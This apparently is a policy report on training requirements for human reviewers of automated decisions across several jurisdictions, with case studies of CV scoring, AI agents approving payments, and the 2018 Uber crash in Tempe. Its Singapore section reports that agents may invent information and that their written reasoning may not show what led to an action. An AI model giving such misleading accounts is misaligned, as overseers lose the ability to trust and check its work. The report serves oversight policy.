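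As it stood in early 2025, *N.Y. State Tech. Law § 401* required reviewers who "understand the risks, limitations, and functionality of, and are trained to use" the system and who have authority to intervene. An earlier print of the bill, New York State Senate's *A. 9430*, referred to "risks and shortcomings" and to review "or" oversight, whereas the later text called for review, oversight and control. The required training covers only use of the system. A vendor's tutorial on operating it might satisfy that part, but the reviewer would still have to learn about the system's risks and limitations elsewhere. The definition sets no minimum training hours and does not require refresher training.

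The governor signed amendments to New York's LOADinG Act on 14 February 2025, according to Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended*. The heading of section 402, which governs the uses the Act permits, now refers to disclosing "automated employment decision-making tools", so an agency should check how much of the original ban remains before relying on it. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 403*, agencies still need "continued and operational meaningful human review", and at least one person responsible for that review must sign an impact assessment at least every two years. This requirement is useful because it gives reviewers who must sign a good reason to ask for proper training first.

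The rules are also spreading beyond state agencies. In December 2025 the teachers' union NYSUT (2025) backed a bill that would extend the Act's protections, partly to preserve the role of public employees. Public.Law's *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 503* now places a parallel duty on "government agencies", with the same review and signature requirements.

Washington State's law on government use of facial recognition, chapter 43.386 of the state code, combines a direct order to train with a test of who counts as a reviewer. As the legislature passed it in 2020, state and local agencies must periodically train everyone who operates a facial recognition service or processes personal data obtained from it. The training must cover at least:

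- what the service can and cannot do;
- how to interpret its output and act on it;
- the rule on meaningful human review, where the agency uses the service for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

Those decisions must have meaningful human review, which only someone who has had this training and has authority to alter the decision can provide. An agency must provide the training whether or not it calls its process automated. But the required training does not include practice at comparing faces, which an officer has to do when the software proposes a match.

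Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial free zone with its own data protection regulations, has published the most detailed account of what reviewers should learn. ADGM's *Data subject rights* (2025) is guidance, and it starts from a general obligation on organisations not to make solely automated decisions with legal repercussions. To keep a system out of that category, ADGM recommends training reviewers to:

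- understand AI and its limitations;
- recognise when the system could be misleading or wrong, and explain why;
- be suitably sceptical of its output and know how often it might be wrong;
- understand how their own expertise complements the system;
- give a meaningful explanation when they reject an output, with a clear route for escalating the case.

Knowing how often the system is wrong is especially valuable, because reviewers should want stronger evidence before overriding a system that is rarely wrong. ADGM also explicitly states that if automation bias leads reviewers to routinely accept the output without using their own judgment, the law may treat the decision as solely automated, whatever the organisation intended. ADGM therefore wants organisations to track how often reviewers accept or reject outputs and to flag routine agreement. High agreement is only a warning sign, since a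 good reviewer of a very accurate system would also agree with it nearly all the time.

### One rejected job application

Suppose an online retailer uses the same CV-scoring tool to hire warehouse supervisors in Leeds and Sacramento. The tool scores applicants from 0 to 100 and recommends rejecting anyone below 60. One applicant gets 54, largely because of a two-year gap in employment.

The application could go to a trained or an untrained recruiter. Both have authority to ignore the score, and both open the CV. The trained recruiter knows that the score measures resemblance to past hires and that the tool tends to underrate people with career gaps. The untrained recruiter thinks a score of 54 means a 54% chance of doing the job well. Both reject the applicant, the trained recruiter because the CV shows no experience of managing people and the untrained one because 54% sounds low. The legal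 position differs even though the outcome is the same.

| | Leeds, under the ICO's draft criteria | Sacramento, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained recruiter | Not solely automated. The retailer should record how the recruiter was involved, but Article 22C safeguards don't apply. | Not ADMT. The duties to give notice, an opt-out and access don't apply. |
| Untrained recruiter | Probably solely automated. The applicant is entitled to information and can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. | ADMT used for a significant decision. The retailer owes a notice before use, an explanation on request and a risk assessment. It owes an opt-out unless an exception applies. |

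The retailer in Leeds could contest the classification of the untrained recruiter's review by pointing out that the Act doesn't mention training, that the ICO's criteria are only a draft, and that the recruiter had real authority and opened the CV. This would be a decent argument if the recruiter had decided from the CV and barely glanced at the score, but it is much weaker here because the recruiter relied on the score and had misunderstood it.

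If the CV explains that the gap was for cancer treatment and the tool takes this into account, the decision would rest partly on health data. Article 22B would then forbid the retailer from making it by solely automated means unless one of two conditions applied. One is that the decision is based entirely on data that the applicant has explicitly consented to the retailer processing. The other requires a substantial public interest ground, and also that the decision is either necessary for a contract with the applicant or required or authorised by law. A retailer hiring supervisors would struggle to show a substantial public interest, and someone who badly wants the job may not feel free to refuse consent. So the recruiter's lack of training could make the rejection unlawful, whereas without the health data it would only have triggered some safeguards.

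In Sacramento, the retailer should have given the notice when or before it collected the applicant's information for the tool. If it gave no notice because it assumed that its recruiters understood the scores, it was already in breach when the untrained recruiter opened the file. Training recruiters afterwards would help only with later applicants.

California also has an exception for hiring. A business need not offer an opt-out if it uses the tool only to assess how well applicants would do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The retailer would still owe the notice and the explanation, but the applicant would have no right under these rules to have a person reconsider the rejection. If the tool's treatment of career gaps unlawfully discriminated against women, for example, the retailer would lose the exception and have to offer an opt-out.

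The retailer might instead avoid offering the opt-out by letting applicants appeal to a human. But that reviewer must also know how to interpret and use the tool's output, so the retailer would still have to train someone, though perhaps only one person, not the whole recruitment team. In the UK, Article 22C gives the Leeds applicant a right to human intervention but doesn't specify what the person who intervenes must know.

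The ICO's definition of automated decision-making excludes systems that only apply a rule a human has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. If the retailer automatically rejected everyone without a forklift licence, this exclusion would probably apply, and the retailer would not need a trained reviewer for those rejections.

### Accepting the automated label

A company can instead skip the training, admit that its decisions are automated and accept the extra duties. This has become easier in the UK. Erskine-Fox (2026) explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the old law generally prohibited solely automated decisions with significant effects, with narrow exceptions, while the new law generally allows them with safeguards. Before February 2026, a company whose human review didn't count risked making a prohibited decision. Now, unless special category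 data is involved, it mainly has to inform people and deal with those who object.

Whether this is worth doing depends more on the time spent on review than on the time spent on training. Suppose the Leeds office gets 10,000 applications a year and rejects 9,500. Reviewing each application for five minutes would take about 830 hours, and training ten recruiters for a day would take another 80. If the tool decided alone and 3% of rejected applicants asked for human intervention, the retailer would spend about 140 hours on those requests, at half an hour each.

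A retailer whose recruiters already read every application should spend 80 hours training them, because this would avoid the 140 hours of interventions and the work of informing applicants. A retailer that doesn't yet review every application would need more than 900 hours of review and training to avoid the same 140 hours, so it will almost certainly choose automation. The UK and California tests are therefore a good way to improve human review where a company already has it, but they give other companies little reason to introduce it.

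Applicants can be better off when a company openly automates its decisions. The heavy-handed reviewer in the earlier example more than doubled the number of errors, so removing such a reviewer would help applicants. The company would also have to tell them that a machine had made the decision and, in the UK, let them challenge it. That is more honest than paying someone to approve scores they don't understand. But safeguards that apply after the decision only help applicants who use them, and many rejected applicants won't.

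A bigger worry is a company that doesn't train its reviewers or admit that its decisions are automated. It can call the tool "decision support", point to the recruiter who clicks the button and change nothing. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the draft impact assessment for the new guidance, cites a survey in which only 1% of UK businesses reported automated decision-making in 2024. The regulator notes that many organisations classify their systems as decision support or analytics, and infers that many of these systems keep some human involvement. In financial services, it reports, 55% of AI applications involved automated decision-making, but only 2% of those were fully autonomous. The legal status of much of the rest depends on what the humans involved know and do.

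The ICO reports that 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and 67% reported significant checking, but these figures don't show whether the reviewers understood the outputs. A recruiter can spend ten minutes checking a score they have misread. According to Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, the ICO's recruitment inquiry found that tools employers called decision support often had no meaningful human involvement in practice.

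The people affected are badly placed to correct this, because a company that believes its reviewers qualify doesn't send the notices that go with automated decisions. An applicant may never learn that a tool scored them, let alone that the recruiter misunderstood the score. The records of human involvement that the ICO advises keeping would help an investigator, but only once someone had a reason to investigate. It would be better to require notice whenever a tool scores a person for a significant decision, whether or not a human makes the final choice. Applicants could then ask what the reviewer knew about the score, and employers could no longer avoid giving notice by overstating their reviewers' competence.

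## What do regulators in Asia, Australia and Brazil require?

Under privacy law in the UK and California, a reviewer's knowledge matters only when a company wants a decision to count as made by a human. South Korea goes further by requiring companies that offer certain AI services to have people supervise those services, but its AI law doesn't specify what the supervisors must know. Singapore gives the most detailed advice on training overseers, though following it is voluntary.

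### South Korea's duty to supervise

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Article 34 contains the duty that matters to overseers, and it covers businesses that offer high-impact AI or products and services that use it. Korean law defines high-impact AI as AI that may significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights in listed fields such as healthcare, hiring, lending and energy. The US definition of high-impact AI depends instead on whether the output is a principal basis for a decision.

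These businesses must manage risks, explain results as far as is technically feasible, protect users, document what they have done and provide for human supervision. Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) summarises the supervision duty as "a mechanism for human intervention and supervision". Article 34 of the Korean act does not mention the supervisor's training, qualifications or authority, whereas the EU's AI Act mentions competence, training and authority.

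Requiring supervision seems to imply requiring competence, since someone who can't interpret an output isn't really supervising it. But an implied requirement would be harder to enforce than the ICO's draft criteria in the UK, which state that a reviewer needs training. A Korean company could argue that it did everything the Act asks by appointing a supervisor and giving that person a stop button.

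It is also unclear whose staff must supervise the AI. The Act places its duties on AI businesses. *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026), a note by the law firm Shin & Kim on the Act and the content industry, divides these into businesses that develop AI and those that use it to provide products or services. A studio that makes a video with somebody else's AI tool is only a user and has no such duties.

IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that the Act itself gives little detail about which companies in the supply chain each requirement covers. For example, a hospital radiologist may use software that marks suspected bleeding on head scans. The software's developer is clearly an AI business. The hospital might be one too, if it is offering patients a service that uses AI, or it might only be a user, in which case the duty to supervise stays with the developer. The developer's staff could notice that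 the software had started missing bleeds in general, but they never see the patient, and only the radiologist could stop a particular wrong report.

A company that isn't sure whether its system is high-impact can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* explains that, under the draft decree, the minister would consider the field of use, its particular features, and how severe, widespread and frequent the risks to basic rights are. The Asia Business Daily reported in November 2025 that the ministry would answer within 30 days.

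The details are in lower-level documents. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes four layers: the Act, the decree, ministry notices on how to comply, and guidelines with checklists and examples. One of the five official guidelines covers the responsibilities of high-impact AI businesses, so it is the natural place to look for advice on choosing and preparing a supervisor. The guidelines are not binding, so a company that ignored advice to train its supervisors would not break the law for that reason alone, but it might find it harder to convince the ministry that those people were really supervising.

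The draft decree also required businesses to publish the main points of their measures, including supervision, with an exception for trade secrets. This could help customers choose between products. It would help more if companies had to publish what training their supervisors had received, since a company could say "our staff monitor the system" whether or not those staff had any expertise.

The penalties for breaching Article 34 are light. The minister can investigate a breach and order the business to correct or stop it. Only a business that ignores the order faces a fine, which can be up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000). That is less than the average annual wage in South Korea, so paying the fine would cost less than employing a supervisor. The order is the more serious threat, because it could interrupt the service.

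Even those fines are on hold. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* reported that the September 2025 draft of the decree included a guidance period before fines. The ministry later set that period at one year or more, so companies have little reason to expect a fine before 22 January 2027. IAPP's *South Korea’s AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argued that the draft delayed the law's consequences and narrowed its reach so much that its regulatory functions became largely symbolic. This looks about right so far for overseers' training, although an investigation after a serious accident could change that.

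The rules may also change before anyone tests them. In August 2026 BSA, a software industry group, asked the ministry to delay a notice on AI safety until the government had finished revising the Act (*「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서*, 2026). The notice concerns a different duty, the safety of advanced AI, but the revision could also change Article 34.

### Singapore's advice on overseeing agents

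Singapore has no equivalent of Article 34. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) instead publishes voluntary frameworks, of which the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* covers overseers in the most detail. An AI agent plans and takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as updating a customer database or paying a supplier. Singapore launched the framework in January 2026, and IMDA revised it in May after hearing from more than 60 companies. The framework itself sets no penalty for organisations that ignore it.

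IMDA accepts that people can't watch everything an agent does. It advises organisations to choose checkpoints where the agent must wait for approval, train people to evaluate those requests, and audit the approvals afterwards. Automated monitoring should cover the rest. IMDA suggests requiring approval for:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare;
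- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently or making a payment;
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median;
- anything else the user wants to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount.

The choice of checkpoints affects how much staff time oversight takes and which errors staff can catch. A hypothetical hotel chain uses an AI agent to pay 400 invoices a day. At two minutes each, approving every payment would take more than 13 hours of staff time. If only large payments and payments to new suppliers need approval, one clerk can review the 30 that qualify each day in an hour. But even a well-trained clerk can miss the agent paying a small invoice from an existing supplier twice, because those payments don't go to the clerk for approval.

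IMDA recommends training overseers to recognise an agent's common failures, such as inconsistent reasoning, reliance on outdated policies, invented information and getting stuck in a loop after an error. When a payment reaches the clerk, this training is more useful than a general warning that AI makes mistakes, because the clerk knows what to check, such as the date on a policy the agent used.

IMDA also warns overseers about chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step text that a model writes before it answers or acts. This text may not show what led to the action, even though it reads like an explanation. If the agent writes that it has matched an invoice to a purchase order, the clerk should open the purchase order to check. A course that taught the clerk only to check whether the reasoning sounded sensible could make automation bias worse.

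IMDA treats domain expertise as a separate requirement from training in how agents fail. Its example is a person who has an agent write software but can't judge whether the code is robust. A two-hour course on agents won't teach that person to judge code, so the organisation needs a different reviewer, or it should limit what the agent can do without one.

IMDA also prefers short, clear approval requests that state the risk over long logs, and it suggests letting people edit an agent's plan when a yes or no isn't enough. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require the overseer to write a justification before approving or rejecting. This would slow down an overseer who approves out of habit, although they could still paste in the same justification every time.

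### Two companies' approaches to approval

The Chinese technology company Tencent described for IMDA's framework how its coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files without permission but needs approval to edit them, run commands or make network requests. When CodeBuddy proposes a complicated command, it explains in plain language what the command will do, which should help engineers who don't recognise every option. But if the same model writes both the command and the explanation, one error could make both wrong in the same way, so engineers still need to know when to read the command itself.

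Permission to edit files expires at the end of a session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for that project. An engineer who thinks each approval covers a single action could allow far more than they intended. CodeBuddy can ask for approval again when a later command looks suspicious, which reduces the risk, but only if the software detects the problem. Training for this tool ought to cover how long each approval lasts.

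X0PA, a recruitment software company, gives the better example of system-specific training. It keeps recruiters in charge of shortlisting and final selection, and teaches them where its AI agents tend to make mistakes. The agents may misread unusual career paths, score candidates with little recorded history less reliably, and miss context in interviews, such as a candidate's way of communicating.

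This is very close to what the untrained recruiter needed in the earlier example, where the online retailer's tool marked down an applicant for a two-year gap in employment. However, the description comes from X0PA itself, and it includes no figures on whether trained recruiters catch more of these errors.

### What an override rate can reveal

IMDA suggests checking that oversight still works by measuring how often people reject or modify an agent's actions and how long they take to respond. A low override rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, and a short response time may be a sign of fatigue or automation bias. IMDA also recommends looking for overseers whose decisions differ greatly from everyone else's.

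An organisation could easily misread the override rate. If an AI gets a share $e$ of cases wrong, and a reviewer overturns a share $h$ of wrong outputs and a share $f$ of correct ones, the override rate is

$$r = eh + (1-e)f.$$

In the earlier example of 1,000 decisions with 50 errors, the selective reviewer overrode 40 decisions (4%) and left 30 errors. The heavy-handed reviewer overrode 125 (12.5%) and left 115 errors. A manager who treats a low override rate as a warning sign would question the selective reviewer, even though that reviewer left fewer errors.

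The organisation can't tell skill from luck by the override rate either. Someone who overturned 40 of the 1,000 decisions at random would also have a rate of 4%. On average, they would catch 2 errors and overturn 38 correct outputs, so 86 decisions would then be wrong. To tell this person from the selective reviewer, the organisation would have to check how many of a sample of each reviewer's overrides were right. About 5% of the random reviewer's overrides would be right, compared with 75% of the selective reviewer's.

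IMDA says only that a low rate "may signal" rubber-stamping, so its advice is compatible with this. A sudden fall in one person's rate is still worth investigating if the AI and the mix of cases haven't changed.

### Keeping the skills that oversight needs

IMDA recommends refresher training on an agent's new features and common mistakes, and a way for users to report actions they had to override. A hotel clerk who rejects a duplicate invoice can then report it to help improve the agent, and trainers could use the report as an example in the next refresher.

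The framework also covers the skills people lose when they hand work to AI. IMDA points out that entry-level tasks often train new staff. If agents take over those tasks, the organisation may have nobody who can do the work when the agents fail. IMDA advises organisations to identify the core skills of each job and give people enough training and real work to keep those skills.

This last recommendation is probably the most expensive, because the hotel chain would have to let junior staff process some invoices by hand, which is slower than using the agent. A company that bought the agent to save on wages will be tempted to skip this recommendation, and the framework allows it to do so because compliance is voluntary.

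### The Monetary Authority's guidelines for finance

Banks and insurers in Singapore face more pressure. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued final guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026). Breaching MAS guidelines isn't an offence, but MAS, which also licenses banks, can consider how well an institution follows them when it assesses that institution's risk.

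Lexplosion Solutions' *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* (2026) reports that, under MAS's November 2025 draft, human oversight was to take account of automation bias and decision fatigue, and institutions were to document interventions. People involved in developing and deploying AI were to have adequate skills and training. It's not clear that the training expectation would cover a loan officer who only approves or rejects what a credit model recommends. To save money, a bank could train only the team that installed the model and claim that was enough, but it would struggle to show that it had addressed the loan officer's automation bias.

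MAS has given institutions longer than the single 12-month transition period it proposed in its draft. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the parts of the final guidelines on board oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027, and those on life cycle controls and capability apply from 7 October 2028. The draft put its expectations about automation bias and staff skills in the parts on life cycle controls and capability. If MAS kept that arrangement, the expectations for a bank's board will apply a year before those on automation bias and staff skills.

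This order makes some sense, since a bank has to find its AI systems and rank their risks before it can decide whom to train. But a large bank already knows about its credit model, so the people who check that model's output could start learning about its errors now. They could use a handbook and case studies that MAS published in March 2026 with a group of 24 banks, insurers and other firms.

MAS plans to consult the industry again in 2027 on guidance for AI agents. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reports that Singapore's government is also considering tougher measures more widely. Some advice that is now voluntary may therefore become mandatory.

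### Japan's guidelines for business

Japan also relies on voluntary advice. Its main document is the AI Guidelines for Business (*AI事業者ガイドライン*, 2025), from the ministries responsible for communications (MIC) and the economy (METI). The guidelines set out principles for all companies that develop, provide or use AI in their business. Under the principle on education, companies should teach the people who work with AI enough to understand it correctly and use it responsibly. The guidelines also warn about excessive reliance on AI, including automation bias.

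A course for overseers could usefully combine these two pieces of advice, but the education principle is about literacy across the company. A Japanese insurer could follow it by giving all its employees the same introduction to AI.

An insurer that ignores the guidelines faces no fine under them. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 changes little, because it asks businesses to cooperate with government policy but contains no penalties. Legislators wanted to encourage companies to use AI and left existing laws to deal with most harms. Japan does have separate, binding rules for people who supervise driverless vehicles.

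### Compulsory training in the Australian government

Australia expressly requires AI training, but only within the federal government. Version 2 of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*, which took effect on 15 December 2025, requires agencies to make training in responsible AI use compulsory for all staff. The previous version only strongly recommended training.

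The policy binds most federal departments and agencies, with exceptions for defence and intelligence. It does not bind private companies or state governments, and it does not create a fine for agencies that fail to train their staff. Each agency must name officials who are accountable for carrying out the policy.

Australia's policy covers more people than the US memo, but its training is less specific. It applies to all staff, including a housing official who reopens a refused claim and may not count as an "operator" under the US memo. Because the same course has to suit people who use AI to tidy up their emails and people who use it to assess claims for disability support, it can't cover any one system's errors in detail.

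The policy encourages agencies to consider further training for staff whose roles call for it, but leaves the decision to them. The government's AI impact assessment goes further by including a question about how agencies will make sure that a system's operators have the skills and training they need. Having to write an answer may well make an agency notice that it has no plan. This is still weaker than a duty to deliver a course on the system, since an agency could promise a course and never check that it took place.

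Australia gives private companies only advice, in the *Guidance for AI Adoption*, which its National AI Centre published in October 2025. The guidance lists six practices for responsible use, the last of which is to maintain human control. It advises businesses to train the people who oversee or use an AI system in what the system can do, where it fails and when to step in. This training is better for an overseer than the compulsory government course because it covers the particular system. The government had earlier considered compulsory safeguards for high-risk AI, but in its National AI Plan of December 2025 it chose to rely mainly on existing laws.

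### Reviewers and data labellers in China

Chinese rules often require companies to employ and train people who work on AI, but most of these people don't oversee its decisions. The clearest training duty covers data labellers, who mark or rate examples that developers use to train a model. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require providers to give labellers necessary training. Labellers do this work before the model is in use and don't check its later answers to customers.

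The *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, treats labellers differently from the staff who monitor a running service. Providers should train labellers in security, test them, let only those who pass do the work, and retrain and retest them regularly. Providers should also have enough monitoring staff for the size of the service and improve it in response to what they find, but the document doesn't set these staff an exam. The monitors are closer to being overseers, though, because they are the ones who might notice a live service going wrong.

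The nearest thing to a training duty for reviewers is in rules on online content that took effect in March 2020, before the current generation of AI. The rules require platforms to employ suitable professionals to manage content, and to train and assess them. Some of these people now check posts that an AI system has flagged or produced, so the duty applies to them in practice. But the rules concern whether content is acceptable, and a moderator can become very good at recognising banned material without learning when the AI fails to flag it. A platform that breaks the rules can expect a warning and an order to correct the problem.

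China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which cover systems that rank posts or match drivers with passengers, require companies to have professional staff and technical support in proportion to the size of the service. They don't specify what the staff should learn. Regulators can issue warnings and, if a company refuses to comply or the case is serious, impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

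China's Personal Information Protection Law also lets people demand an explanation of an important automated decision and refuse it if it was made only by automated means. A company would then need a human to decide, but the law doesn't specify what that person must know about the system. It does require companies to train employees regularly in data security, but that training would not help a bank clerk notice that an AI has misread an applicant's file.

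As in Japan, the people who supervise driverless vehicles are a special case, with more specific rules of their own.

### Brazil's unfinished bill

Brazil's main proposal, Bill 2338/2023, says more than the Korean Act about what an overseer must be able to do. The bill as introduced in May 2023 required human supervision of high-risk AI, arranged so that the supervisors could:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
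- stay aware of the tendency to trust its output too much;
- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or ignore or reverse its output;
- intervene in the system or stop it.

This list effectively covers automation bias, and it includes both the supervisor's knowledge and the power to act on it. It closely resembles the EU's list of abilities for overseers. The bill didn't say that companies had to train supervisors, but most supervisors would probably need training to acquire the first three abilities. A company could argue, sometimes correctly, that an experienced employee already had them. The bill's maximum penalty was 50 million reais per violation or, for a company, 2% of its revenue, so neglecting this duty could cost far more than neglecting South Korea's.

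The Senate approved an amended version on 10 December 2024 that included a right to human review of decisions by high-risk systems. The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, which set up a special committee in 2025 to examine it. The Chamber can change the text, which would send it back to the Senate, and the president can veto parts of the final bill. The list of abilities therefore shows what Brazilian legislators have been considering and is not a settled duty for companies.

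Brazil's general data protection law offers much less. It lets people request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing, but in 2019 the president vetoed a provision that would have required a human to carry out that review. A bank can therefore argue that it may use another algorithm to review a customer's complaint, in which case training rules for human reviewers would not help the customer.

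### How much each instrument demands

The instruments that expressly require training don't mandate a course on the particular AI system a person oversees. IMDA and Australia's National AI Centre recommend such training, but their advice is voluntary. A company that must supervise high-impact AI in South Korea could sensibly use IMDA's list of failures and checkpoints to train its supervisors, but Korean law does not require this.

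The table leaves out China's rules for data labellers because they don't concern oversight. MAS's guidelines are the hardest to classify. They belong with the voluntary advice because breaching them is not an offence, but a bank would be unwise to treat them as optional.

| Instrument | Who should learn or be able to do what | Consequence of failing |
|---|---|---|
| **Express training duties** | | |
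| Australian government AI policy, version 2 | All agency staff, in responsible AI use | No fine; named officials are accountable within government |
| China's 2020 rules on online content | Platforms' content staff; subject not specified | Warning and order to correct |
| **Oversight duties silent on training** | | |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Businesses must provide human supervision of high-impact AI | Order to correct or stop, then a fine of up to 30 million won; fines on hold |
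| China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms | Companies must have enough professional staff | Warning, then a fine of up to 100,000 yuan |
| Brazil's Bill 2338/2023, as introduced | Supervisors must be able to understand, interpret and override the system | None unless enacted; proposed fines of up to 50 million reais |
| **Voluntary advice** | | |
| IMDA's framework for agents | Overseers, in how agents fail; users, in keeping their core skills | None |
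| MAS's guidelines | In the draft, staff who develop and deploy AI | May count against the institution in MAS's risk assessment |
| Japan's AI Guidelines for Business | People who work with AI, in general literacy | None |
| Australia's Guidance for AI Adoption | People who oversee or use a system, in its limits and when to step in | None |

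## What training is required in driverless transport and in medicine?

Some governments set entry requirements for people who supervise driverless vehicles. California, for example, requires anyone who drives a robotaxi remotely to have a good driving record, take training on the particular system and undergo an assessment. In medicine, US rules on AI apply mainly to the product. The manufacturer must show the Food and Drug Administration that people can use it safely, and the hospital largely decides what its doctors should know about the AI's mistakes.

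### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the system made a mistake.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, published its findings in November 2019. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was roughly 110 metres away, but the software kept reclassifying her and didn't predict that she would cross its path. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The operator was looking down at her phone, which police said was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the impact.

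The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and inadequate measures against complacency. Uber banned operators from using phones and filmed them, but managers rarely checked the footage. A few months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, so nobody was sitting beside the operator to notice her using a phone.

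Uber had trained this operator, so an inspector who checked only whether she had completed the course would have found nothing wrong. More lessons on the technology probably wouldn't have saved Herzberg. The operator needed to stay alert for hours while the car usually drove well, and her employer needed to notice that she wasn't.

Uber suspended its tests and resumed them in December 2018 with two people in each car, real-time monitoring of their attention and the car's built-in emergency braking left on. The NTSB, which can only make recommendations, urged Arizona to require a plan for keeping operators attentive before allowing a company to test. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator, who had the least control over how the job was designed, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

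### California's rules for three jobs

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026 and is phasing them in, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). In a paper for a legislative hearing, the California State Assembly (2026) called the changes the most significant since the state first permitted driverless testing in April 2018.

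The California DMV's rules, *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguish three jobs. A test driver sits in the driver's seat, as Uber's operator did. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates from elsewhere. A remote assistant advises the vehicle or gives it a new goal but doesn't drive it. If a robotaxi stops behind a broken-down lorry, the assistant might confirm that the lorry isn't going to move and suggest a way round, whereas a remote driver would steer the car round it.

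| | Test driver | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| State permit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Driving record | Valid licence for three years, with at most one violation point and no at-fault crash causing injury or death; no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | Same | Valid licence |
| Training | The system's capabilities and limits, taught partly behind the wheel; defensive driving; recovering from hazards | The driving system, when to escalate a problem, the remote controls and each assigned type of task | The driving system, when to escalate a problem, the remote tools and each assigned type of request |
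| Assessment | None specified, but the company must certify that the driver is competent | Required before certification for each type of task | Required before certification for each type of request |
| Records | Date the driver completed training | Current list of who can do which task | Current list of who can handle which request |

The best part of these rules is the requirement to certify people for each type of task. If a company treats blocked lanes and flooded roads as different types of request, an assistant trained only on blocked lanes is not allowed to answer a question about a flood. The rules make system-specific training mandatory, which the general AI rules in Asia and Australia do not.

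California's current approach is also stricter than its earlier one. In 2018 a company had to run a training programme for remote operators and certify that each had completed it, according to CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018). The assessment must now help the company judge whether a person is ready for the specific work. But the company still writes and marks the test, and the state sets no minimum number of hours or pass mark.

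The rules for test drivers changed less. The 2024 version, reproduced in Justia's *California Code of Regulations* (2024), already required companies to have a training programme and give the DMV a course outline. Companies must now also send a revised outline within ten business days of adopting a material change. The training must suit the driver's experience and the maturity of the technology. This makes sense because a prototype that fails every few miles requires a different kind of attention from one that fails once a month.

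Of the three roles, only the test driver has no express assessment, which is odd because that is the job that went wrong in Tempe. The test driver must be aware of what the system is doing and what is happening on the road, or actively monitor the vehicle, and must be able to take over immediately. But the training requirements don't mention complacency, and the rules for the job don't require a second person or a camera that checks the driver's attention. A company could therefore repeat Uber's main mistakes in supervision without breaching the training section.

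The company must describe how it will assess and reduce the risk of fatigue among remote drivers. It doesn't have to do this for remote assistants, although an assistant may spend a long shift waiting for requests and then have to understand an unfamiliar street within seconds. The lighter driving-record requirement for assistants seems reasonable because they don't steer, but the missing fatigue requirement is harder to justify.

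In an emergency, remote drivers and assistants must also be able to immobilise the vehicle, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from police or firefighters. Since 1 July 2026, a company applying to test lighter vehicles without a driver has had to certify that its staff will answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. It must also tell its vehicles to leave or avoid an emergency zone within two minutes of receiving an order.

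The detailed training rules may not cover everyone who answers those calls. The company can have any "remote operations support personnel" with situational awareness answer them, and the DMV's definition of remote operations support includes customer support and dispatching. Someone who only takes the call and passes on the message might be neither a remote driver nor a remote assistant, even though a firefighter beside a burning car would want that person to be able to stop the car.

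California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same rules for remote staff to commercial service as to testing. California does not cap the number of vehicles per remote assistant, but a company must explain how it decides how many assistants it needs. A well-trained assistant could therefore still have too many cars to help.

### The UK's plan to license the company

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the government license companies to operate vehicles with nobody in charge on board. A licensed operator would be responsible for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. It would have to be of good repute, financially sound and competent to do that job. The Act's licensing sections do not prescribe training for the employees who would watch the vehicles.

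The licensing scheme isn't in force yet. The government expects to bring the Act's remaining provisions into force in late 2027, according to the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026). In its *Call for Evidence Developing AV Regulatory Framework* (December 2025), the department was still asking what training, skills assessments, health checks and vetting remote staff should have, and how many vehicles one assistant should support at once. The government planned to consult again in the second half of 2026, after drafting the rules, according to TransportXtra's *Self driving technology framework consultation launched*.

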